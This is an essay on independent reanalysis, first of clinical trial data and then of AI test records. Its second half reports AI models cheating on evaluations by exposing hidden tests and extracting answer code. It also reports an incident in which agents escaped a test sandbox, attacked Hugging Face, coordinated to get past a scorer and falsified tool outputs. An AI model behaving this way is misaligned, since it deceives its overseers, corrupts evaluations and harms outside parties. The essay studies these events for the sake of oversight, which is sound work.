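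Nobody appears to have measured whether sharing trial data changes how companies report their trials. In *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*, Ohmann, Moher and colleagues (2021) reviewed 93 studies of data sharing, found a gap in the evidence about its impact, and called for high-quality research on whether sharing makes medical research more valuable. Any deterrent effect would be even harder to measure, because researchers would have to estimate how many misleading papers were never written.

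It would be difficult to tell whether sharing data led companies to follow trial protocols more faithfully in their articles. One could compare each company's articles from before and after it began sharing, but companies came under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and trial registration rules at about the same time. The companies that volunteered first may also have been the most careful to begin with.

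A regulator could run a better test by choosing some new trials at random and telling their sponsors at the start that independent analysts would reanalyse the data. If those sponsors then stuck to their planned outcomes and reported harms more fully than the others did, it would be good evidence that expecting a check improves reporting. The regulator would also learn how often ordinary trials fail such a check.

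## How often a reanalysis changes the conclusion

About a third of the reanalyses of clinical trials published by early 2014 came to a different conclusion from the original article. But in three later surveys, researchers chose the trials before asking for the data. They got usable data for 31 of 229 trials and contradicted none of the published conclusions. Neither figure is the true rate, because published reanalyses tend to cover trials that somebody already had a reason to question, while the surveys mostly checked the main results of trials whose sponsors were willing to share.

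### Reanalyses that reached print

Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, searched the medical database MEDLINE from its beginning to March 2014 for articles that used a randomised trial's participant data to retest the trial's original hypothesis. According to a Stanford University news article, Conger's *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (2014), they screened nearly 3,000 articles and read 226 in full. They found only 37 reanalyses.

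Thirteen of the 37 reanalyses (35%) implied different advice about whom to treat. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 22% to 51%. Nine of the 13 implied that doctors should treat more patients, three that they should treat different patients, and one that they should treat fewer.

This pattern is surprising if reanalysis is supposed to catch exaggerated claims. It is probably because 32 of the 37 reanalyses shared at least one author with the original article, and only five were entirely independent. Researchers who reanalyze their own trial presumably often hope to find a benefit they missed the first time.

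Eighteen of the reanalyses used a different statistical approach, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. Four reanalyses reversed the direction of the treatment effect, two changed its size, and four changed whether it was statistically significant. At most ten reanalyses therefore changed the result in one of these ways, so at least three of the 13 that changed the advice did so without changing the effect's direction, size or statistical significance.

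Conger describes two of the trials. The first tested injections to close bleeding veins in the oesophagus. Its authors concluded that the injections reduced deaths but didn't prevent further bleeding. Reanalysts using a different model of risk concluded that the injections prevented further bleeding but didn't reduce deaths. The second trial compared two dosing schedules for an anaemia drug. Its conclusion changed because the reanalysts used an updated blood-count threshold for starting treatment, which doesn't mean the original authors made a mistake.

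In the study, 35% of published reanalyses changed the original trial's conclusion. That is not a share of all published trials, so it doesn't support the opening claim of Conger's article that as many as a third of published randomised trials could be reanalysed in ways that change their conclusions. John Ioannidis, the study's senior author, says in the same article that the figure "may be partly an artifact", because a reanalysis that confirms the original is very hard to publish.

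### Surveys that chose the trials first

One way around this problem is to choose trials by a fixed rule, ask for all their data, and report every result. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues did this in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018), using trials published in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which require authors to share trial data as a condition of publication. They found 37 trials covered by these rules, most of them without industry funding, and obtained usable data for 17 (46%). One researcher then repeated each trial's main analysis exactly as the article described it.

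Reanalysis reproduced the published results on all primary outcomes for 14 of the 17 trials. For two others, it found discrepancies that didn't change the conclusion. The last article didn't explain its statistical adjustment clearly enough for anyone to repeat it, and its authors never answered a request for clarification.

One of the two discrepancies was a programming mistake. In a trial of a brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide, the article described an analysis that counts only each patient's first new attempt, but the code counted repeated attempts by the same patient as separate cases. Correcting this left the hazard ratio at 0.17 and barely widened its confidence interval. In the other trial, which tested electrical brain stimulation for back pain, the p-value for one pain measurement went from 0.58 to 0.13. That is a bigger change than Naudet and colleagues suggest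 when they call the differences slight, although neither value is statistically significant.

In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) identified 292 main studies of medicines that the EU approved between 2017 and 2019, drew 62 at random, and asked the sponsoring companies for the data. They received data for ten (16%), after a median wait of 253 days.

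Pfizer objected on Vivli that this project lacked scientific merit. That objection looks weak, because a journal had already sent the plan to peer reviewers and agreed to publish the study whatever it found.

One member of the team gathered the data and protocols. A second, who had not seen any published results or the company's statistical analysis plan, wrote his own plan and analysed the primary outcomes. Two colleagues then compared his conclusions with the company's. If the conclusions differed, he received the company's plan and corrected any departures from it that he had no good reason for.

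All 23 primary outcomes in the ten trials eventually supported the company's conclusion. Sixteen did so at the first attempt, and the other seven, from five trials, did so only after the second step. The protocol alone therefore didn't always contain enough detail to reproduce the result.

The table also includes two other surveys. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) reports the first. The second is unfinished, and Naudet describes it in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*.

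| Survey | Trials chosen | Data obtained | Same conclusion | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues: two medical journals | 37 | 17 | 16 | 0 |
| Siebert and colleagues: EU drug approvals | 62 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bergeat and colleagues: ten surgical journals | 130 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Naudet, unfinished: YODA, Vivli and CSDR | 62 | at least 21 | 18 of 21 | 3 awaiting a second check |

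The three finished surveys confirmed 30 conclusions and overturned none. If this kind of check changed the conclusion in 10% of such trials, the chance of seeing no changes in 30 trials would be only about 4%, so the true rate is probably lower than 10%.

The unfinished survey matters because its trials came from the platforms themselves. By early 2022 the team had agreement for 90% of the 62 trials, but it withdrew its Vivli requests in early 2024, blaming slow peer review of its plan and slow contracts, particularly during the pandemic. By the time it withdrew, it had reanalysed all six trials from YODA, 15 of the 33 from Vivli, and none from CSDR. Three of these 21 trials did not match, and a second statistician still had to examine them. If all three discrepancies stood, the rate would be 14%, with an interval of about 5% to 35%, so it would be worth paying someone to finish the survey.

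Florian Naudet took part in all four surveys. Nobody appears to have published a larger random sample of trials since, and one from an unconnected group would make the low rate more convincing.

Other kinds of research do worse on reanalysis. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a scoping review, describes a check of 35 articles from a journal with a data-sharing policy. Outsiders could reproduce 11 without the authors' help and another 11 with it, but in each of the other 13 they could not reproduce at least one number. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* covers 11 studies of joint replacement that used a registry of surgical patients. Reanalysis changed the conclusions of seven. Researchers using a registry have to decide which patients to include and what to adjust for, whereas a randomised trial's protocol normally settles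 much of this beforehand.

Sharing the original code seems to make reproduction much easier, according to the scoping review, but Naudet and colleagues got code for only seven trials. *Use of an Open Science Checklist and Reproducibility of Findings*, by Dewi, Rethlefsen and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at *The BMJ* and *BMJ Open* to test whether an open science checklist during peer review makes results more reproducible.

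### What a successful reproduction can miss

One of the four surgical trials that Bergeat and colleagues classed as fully reproduced had no outcome data for 115 of its 203 patients, and its analysis covered only the other 88. In the imaginary back-pain trial, 20 dropouts out of 200 were enough to decide whether the drug succeeded, so repeating the arithmetic on fewer than half the patients gives very little evidence about whether a treatment works.

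Siebert and colleagues found another example in a trial of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that hasn't responded to other drugs. The protocol allowed the company to formally test the lower dose only if the higher dose succeeded. The higher dose failed, but the article still reported a p-value of 0.027 for the lower dose and said the trial provided "supportive evidence" for the drug. The numbers were accurate. Siebert and colleagues recorded the trial as reproduced and separately noted the "spin", meaning that the article made the results sound better than they were.

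The finished surveys also covered only primary outcomes, and mostly used data that the trial teams had already cleaned and coded. The main results of Study 329 and the alteplase trial ECASS III would presumably have passed such a check, and nobody would have looked for the harms missing from the Infuse papers. The low rate of contradiction therefore applies to a narrow kind of error and doesn't show that trial reports in general are reliable.

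Privacy measures also make the results harder to interpret. In two diabetes trials, Siebert and colleagues' estimates of the drug's effect differed from the company's by up to 0.23 standard deviations, above the team's threshold of 0.10 for discussing a difference. The company said anonymisation made an exact match impossible even with its own code. Because the drug had a large effect either way, the team reasonably counted the results as reproduced. With a smaller effect, a discrepancy of that size could change the conclusion, and an outsider couldn't tell whether anonymisation or a mistake had caused it.

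Trials whose data outsiders can't get may also be worse than the others. Naudet and colleagues point out that authors who are confident in their results may share more readily. Siebert and colleagues cite a survey in which 97% of trialists were willing to share data for a meta-analysis but only 73% for a reanalysis. Some of the reluctant trialists may just dislike the extra work or fear unfair treatment. But if reanalysis would have changed the conclusions of 10% of the 52 trials missing from the European survey, the overall rate for the 62 trials would be about 8%, even though all ten available trials passed.

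### A routine check of a heart catheter

Most of the individual reanalyses described so far began with an accusation, but in *Feasibility, Process, and Outcomes of Cardiovascular Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, Gay, Baldridge and Huffman (2017) reanalyzed SMART-AF to find out how hard it was to reproduce a company trial through YODA. They chose SMART-AF because it was the only cardiovascular trial on the platform.

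The trial tested a catheter for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors thread it into the heart and destroy small areas of tissue that help cause the irregular beat. This model also measures how hard its tip presses against the heart wall. The trial enrolled 172 patients at 21 sites and had no comparison group, so no reanalysis could show whether the catheter worked better than another one.

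Gay and colleagues took 11 months to go from proposal to final analysis. They estimated that 74.0% of patients were free of irregular rhythms a year after the procedure, compared with 76.4% in the original report, and the intervals overlapped almost completely. Serious complications were rare in both analyses.

A second measure, the share of patients with no recurrence during follow-up, was 65.8% in one analysis and 75.6% in the other. The authors say the higher figure is theirs, although the order in which they print the numbers suggests the reverse. If their statement is right, the independent analysis made the company's product look better.

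The reanalysts couldn't reproduce SMART-AF's original regression models or its analyses of how hard the catheter had pressed. In an interview, *Cardiovascular Study Demonstrates Clinical Trial Data Sharing Is Feasible*, Hawkins Gay blamed data that were missing or couldn't be located. The gap is significant because measuring pressure is the catheter's special feature. On the main result, though, the SMART-AF reanalysis is what one would expect of most routine checks, with months of work and some unresolved questions but no scandal.

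### Why published reanalyses look worse

Selection alone could produce a figure like Ebrahim's. Suppose reanalysis would change the conclusions of 50 trials out of 1,000. Outsiders reanalyse half of those 50 and publish the results, producing 25 articles that report a change. They do the same for 5% of the other 950 trials, producing about 48 articles that report no change. About 34% of the published reanalyses then report a change, although reanalysing all 1,000 trials would change the conclusions of only 5%.

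In this example, a trial that would change is ten times as likely as any other to end up as a published reanalysis. The multiple needed to produce the 35% that Ebrahim and colleagues found depends on the true rate:

| True share of trials that would change | How many times as likely their reanalyses must be to appear |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 26 |
| 5% | about 10 |
| 10% | about 5 |
| 20% | about 2 |
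| 35% | 1 (no selection) |

Selection could produce nearly a tenfold difference because it happens at two stages. If critics are three times as likely to pick a trial with a real problem, and a reanalysis that finds a problem is three times as likely to be published, the combined effect is ninefold.

Critics often pick analyses that do have problems. *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis render interpretations*, a letter about a trial of a heat-safety programme for farm workers, argues that the trial's statistics didn't properly account for the workers being grouped in crews. Members of a crew share the same conditions, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. The researchers didn't hand over the data, despite having promised to on reasonable request, but they reran one analysis themselves, and only one of its three significant effects remained significant.

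A trial of vitamin C and kiwifruit drew similar criticism, but its conclusions held when an independent biostatistician, hired by the researchers, reanalysed the data. *Reply to Vorland et al* explains that the journal would not replace the original paper, because nothing important had changed, and also declined a separate article on the reanalysis because it would come too close to duplicating the first. Both decisions are understandable, but if every journal did the same, only reanalyses that overturned something would be published as articles.

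Siebert and colleagues found 88 publications produced by late 2019 from research with data from YODA, Vivli and CSDR, and only three were reanalyses. The reanalysis of Study 329 contradicted the original article, and the reanalysis of TORCH, another drug trial, suggested that the original had overestimated the treatment's effect. The third, of SMART-AF, did not challenge the original. Three reanalyses are too few to calculate a rate from, but the result fits the same pattern.

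People still quote the inflated rate as if it applied to ordinary trials. Gay said in his interview that results change "more than one-quarter of the time in reproduction analyses". None of the three finished surveys that tried to reproduce a set of trials chosen by rule found a rate that high.

### False alarms

In an earlier conference abstract, *Meta-epidemiology of re-analyses of randomized controlled trial data*, Ebrahim and colleagues warned that reanalysis "may also cause confusion". The risk is greater if few trials have real problems. Suppose outsiders reanalyze 1,000 trials, 50 of which have conclusions that should change. They catch 40 of those, but through mistakes or poor choices they also wrongly contradict 5% of the other 950, or about 48. More than half of the 88 trials they report as overturned would be sound.

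Such mistakes do happen. The rosiglitazone reanalysts missed dozens of deaths, and in an esketamine trial, Siebert's reanalyst included six patients who had never been randomised. If a second analyst with the same error rates independently checked the 88 reversals, they would confirm about 32 of the 40 real ones and only two or three of the 48 false ones. In practice the benefit of a second analyst would be smaller, because two analysts can misread the same confusing file in the same way.

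A sound trial's result is also more likely to be overturned if several teams reanalyse the data. Each team might make reasonable choices, but the reanalysis that happens to overturn the result gets the attention. A single team that wants a particular answer can also try several methods until one gives it.

The investigators behind PACE, a publicly funded British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, accused their critics of something like this. The trial had found that cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise helped patients, but Wilshire and colleagues reanalysed it and reported null results. In their response, *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the investigators say the critics had no clear plan set in advance and left out one of the trial's four treatment groups. They also say both treatments still did significantly better than standard care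 until the critics applied an excessive correction for multiple tests.

That correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. The critics multiplied by five or six, while the investigators thought two was right. A raw p-value of 0.015 would become 0.03 under the investigators' correction, which is still significant, but at least 0.075 under the critics', which is not. Someone who picks the multiplier after seeing the p-values can therefore decide whether the result is significant.

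The two sides also disagreed about how to score the primary outcomes. Wilshire and colleagues used the scoring that the investigators had originally proposed, while the investigators defended the scoring in their final approved plan. Siebert and colleagues sensibly used the first version of the protocol when patients or staff knew who was getting which treatment, because investigators in such trials might change an outcome after noticing how patients were doing. In double-blind trials, they used the last version from before the blinding ended. Patients in PACE knew whether they were exercising or talking to a therapist, so by this rule the critics were right to prefer the original scoring, though the rule doesn't justify their correction. The investigators add that the original scoring gave similar relative effects when they tried it.

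PACE was publicly funded, which removes the commercial motive for misreporting a trial but not other motives, such as researchers' wish to protect their reputations. Outsiders working under RIAT, the initiative behind the Study 329 reanalysis, have since reanalysed TADS, another publicly funded trial that they considered misreported. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded TADS, which tested the antidepressant fluoxetine in teenagers.

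### Registering the plan

The usual safeguard against a motivated reanalysis is to require analysts to register a protocol publicly before they open the data. Naudet and colleagues registered theirs in November 2016. They planned to treat any estimate off by more than 2% as a failure to reproduce. After reanalysing a couple of trials, they decided this rule was sometimes meaningless and relied on clinical and statistical judgement instead.

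The change was probably right, since a 2% difference in an estimate close to zero is trivial. But the team made the change after seeing some of the results, and it gave them more freedom to call a result reproduced. Readers can take this into account because the team had registered the original rule and declared the change.

Siebert and colleagues went further with a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the results before anyone knows them. This also deals with the problem the kiwifruit team faced, because the journal can't turn down a reanalysis for confirming the original. The process can be slow, though, and waiting for peer review of a registered report was one of the delays that stopped Naudet's last survey.

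Withholding the published result from the reanalyst is another useful safeguard, though it works less well for famous trials, because everyone in the field already knows the results. Even Siebert's reanalyst knew that regulators had approved all the drugs, so he could guess that most of the trials had been positive.

Critics who register a protocol can still single out a company they dislike. Choosing trials at random prevents this, but only if the sponsors of the chosen trials then hand over the data.

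## AI test results examined by outsiders

Outsiders can check an AI developer's published scores by reading the records of the original test, as reanalysts did with the trial data for Infuse and paroxetine. Outsiders with access to the model and the tasks can also rerun the test as often as they can afford to, whereas nobody could repeat the alteplase trial on the same 821 stroke patients.

### What an AI test leaves behind

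The counterpart of individual participant data in AI testing is the *test record*, the full log of a run (one attempt by a model at one task). It contains the prompt (the instructions the model received), the model's outputs, its tool calls (commands it sends to other software, for example to open a file) and its score. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought can be the best evidence of how a model got its answer, but developers often keep the raw version private.

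If a developer announces that its model solved 60% of 100 tasks, readers learn about as much as they did when the back-pain company announced that 58.8% of patients had responded. To check the figure, an analyst needs the 100 test records, among other things.

| In a drug trial | In an AI test | What an analyst can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's record | Test record | How the model got its answer |
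| Protocol and analysis plan | Task instructions and rules for counting runs | Whether the developer changed the rules after seeing the results |
| Definition of a response | Scoring code | Whether wrong answers passed or right ones failed |
| How clinics gave the treatment | Harness and settings | How much of the score is due to the surrounding software |
| Product and dose | Exact model version | Whether a new test would measure the same product |

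The *harness* is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools during a test and collects its answers. It also controls how much of its own earlier work the model can see, which can matter a lot in a long task.

### Reading old records or running the test again

A reanalysis of old test records can show that the scoring code accepted wrong answers or that the developer left out failed runs. Checking whether the model would do as well again requires a retest, which produces new records and may give a different score by chance. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so two properly run tests could easily give 55% and 65%.

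When an outsider's retest gives a very different score, the developer may have made a mistake, or the outsider may have used a different harness or a newer version of the model. It is hard to tell which without the original records.

Outsiders can neither reanalyse a test's records nor rerun the test if the developer withholds the records and the model is unavailable, either because it was only used internally or because it has been withdrawn. Even if they can use the model, they can't repeat a test that the developer keeps private. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test it built to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

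That difference is impressive, but its meaning depends on the number of runs and on what the scoring code counted as going too far. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3% if the 0% came from 100 runs, or about 26% if it came from ten. An outsider could write a similar test for Astra, but a different result on different tasks wouldn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

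METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR access to the model and its raw chain of thought for the evaluation. METR ran the test itself, so it didn't need to ask OpenAI for test records.

METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It used the results to estimate what it calls the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete half the time.

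GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

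METR's estimate depended enormously on how it treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It gets seven passing scores, four of them by cheating. If the analyst counts the cheating attempts as failures, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, or 30%. If the analyst drops them, it succeeded in three of six, or 50%. If they count as successes, the rate is 70%. The same ten attempts could therefore put the estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time below 16 hours, at exactly 16 hours or above it.

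As with the dropouts in the back-pain trial, no option is fully satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure is reasonable because the model didn't do the task, but the model might have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't demonstrate. Leaving it out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

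Nobody could have discovered this from the scores alone. A run that passes by cheating gets the same score as one that passes legitimately, so the scores alone would have given the estimate of over 270 hours. Someone had to examine the records and decide which passes were genuine to get the other two estimates.

The 11.3-hour estimate still counts any cheating METR missed as success, and any honest run it mistook for cheating as failure. METR acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how it detects cheating, and that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To check which runs METR labeled as cheating, a second analyst would need the same records, not just the published estimates.

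METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is sensible, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it understood that they would check only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But it adds that OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under YODA's rules, by comparison, the company sees a paper's abstract before publication.

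### Cheating and broken tasks in Terminal-Bench

Independent checks are easier when a test is public. One example is Terminal-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agents work through a computer's command line. Outsiders submit results to the public leaderboard, and the organisers can inspect the runs behind them.

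The Terminal-Bench team announced in an update on its leaderboard's integrity that an AI judge would check every passing run in a submission for cheating. Agents most often cheat by finding solutions on the internet, which is hard to prevent when the tasks are public and the agents are allowed online. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the team planned to publish the judge's code so that submitters could check their own runs before submitting them. The team also relies on the public to spot cheating by submitters after results appear.

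This is close to routine reanalysis, and it covers every submission, not just the suspicious ones. But a judge that reviews only passing runs can only lower a score, because it misses agents that did the task correctly but failed a faulty test.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). They describe three sources of problems in such benchmarks: instructions that specify too much, scoring programs that specify too little, and test environments that change when outside software does. They released the corrected tasks as version 2.1.

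The corrections raised scores across 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points, or about 11 more of the 89 tasks solved. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 19 agents, that is a typical shift of one or two places.

So the audit changed the reported scores considerably, but not which agents came out best. However, a developer that compared its new agent's score on version 2.1 with a rival's score on version 2.0 could appear to be as much as 12 points ahead even if the two agents were equally good.

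In the audit, Buchanan and colleagues corrected problems with the tasks themselves, so at least some of the new scores presumably come from new runs rather than a reanalysis of old records. An analyst can fix a faulty scoring program and rescore the saved answers, but if the instructions or the environment were wrong, the agents never had a fair attempt at the task and have to run it again.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

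The harness can change a score even more than broken tasks can. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose goals players must work out without instructions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under different harnesses.

ARC Prize got these scores from separate test runs under two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's internal reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories so the model can keep using its earlier work.

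ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from separate runs, so neither is a reanalysis of the other. Astra played the games again with a different kind of memory and took different actions, so recounting the 62.7% runs could not have produced 99.9%. METR, by contrast, got three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting one set of runs in different ways. The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses was 45 points at the high setting and 36 at the maximum.

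Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter is better for measuring what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize plans to keep reporting both, clearly labeled.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness, with some justification. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own harness, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six. OpenAI was retesting its own product and had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize also found a large difference when it tested Astra with the same two features.

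According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made this mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement also used the 99.9% figure. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Under the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). That could be chance, a software fault or a real quirk of the model, and someone would have to read the records, not just the scores, to find out. ARC Prize has published its testing code, so outsiders can repeat the test on the public games, though presumably not on the semi-private ones used for the headline scores. Even ARC Prize has an incomplete record of the 99.9% runs, because it can't see the internal reasoning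 that the Provider Adapter preserves. It can verify Astra's moves and score but can't fully trace how the model chose those moves.

### What investigators could see after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models when AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. METR and Redwood published a joint report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

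Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine researchers, and eventually read or searched about 1,300 test records, all with the raw chain of thought. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

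OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, and how the agents reasoned, cooperated and concealed their actions. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated it. The scope also excluded earlier misbehaviour during training and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems.

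OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private report to the company contained over 100. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Unlike most reanalysts of drug trials, they also admit that their care not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

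The investigators found out that their data were incomplete by comparing the records they had with the agents' messages, and this check is the most useful part of the investigation for anyone designing such a system. OpenAI first gave them about 80 records that it had selected, and then about 200 more. It also gave them the contents of an improvised message board that the agents had used to communicate, so they could trace messages to the agents that wrote them and check whether they had those agents' records.

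The investigators' analysis suggested that the records OpenAI first supplied covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and supplied a much larger set, which they estimate covered a bit over 90%. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have published with the smaller set. The investigators could detect the gap only because they had a second source to check the records against. The teams that reviewed Medtronic's data on Infuse had no comparable source that could have revealed the company's missing chart review.

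The investigators couldn't do a retest because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that they couldn't use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). This was a sensible precaution, but it left the records as the only evidence, and the investigators couldn't consult those freely once they had left the building. They say in several places that this kept them from confirming a detail, much as the rosiglitazone team couldn't recheck its count of deaths after losing access to GSK's files.

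There was also far too much material for three people to read. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This was a little like having a Study 329 author code the adverse events, though without the model the investigators couldn't have covered nearly as much in the time.

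### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI said in its first public statement that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. It gave much the same explanation in its August technical report, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was not the main reason. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents found a way to generate the required answers without doing the tasks. But their reasoning logs contain many passages about a scorer that would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents' joint work went into getting past this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a scorer.

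The two explanations overlap. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to hide cheating from automated scorers, and the investigators found that some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. The outside account is more convincing on the main motive because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. Guarding the answers better can protect a developer from agents that are only looking for answers, but it does little to stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

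The accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. Agents had falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of the records that OpenAI supplied, or more than 7%. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the records the investigators received, but then the investigators were not working from the most reliable version.

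Clinical reanalysts have to consider whether a sponsor or clinic altered the data. They don't normally have to worry that the patients did.

The outside report also gave the public a better idea of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. That probably confuses agents with models, since OpenAI had said from the start that more than one model was involved. Each model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

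Both reports leave questions open. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators say only that the instructions restricted the agents to one specified way of solving each task and warned that other approaches would fail. The exact wording could matter because METR had earlier observed that prompts affect how often models cheat.

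The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment. Other researchers can compare the two documents, but they would need OpenAI's permission to examine the records the disagreements depend on.

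## What a reanalysis system for AI tests would need

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to read its test records, and it set the period they could investigate. A permanent system would let outsiders check a developer's tests without waiting for an invitation. Drug trials are a fairly good guide to what it would need, because most of the requirements correspond to something that went wrong when outsiders tried to reanalyse a trial. AI companies and evaluators have also asked for some of these things, and the other requirements are inferences from the drug cases.

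### A register of every test

The teams that reviewed Infuse never learned of Medtronic's chart review because they had no list of the company's studies. This suggests that AI testing needs a public register where developers enter each test before running it and can't delete the entry if they dislike the result.

Unpublished tests are a problem in AI. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation didn't mention any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run some without publishing the results, and that outsiders had no way to know. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which developers usually report such tests.

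A developer can also run a test several times and publish the result it likes best. In a test for dangerous abilities, that is usually the lowest score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 50 dangerous tasks. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score, the published score will average about 13%, even though every number in the report is accurate.

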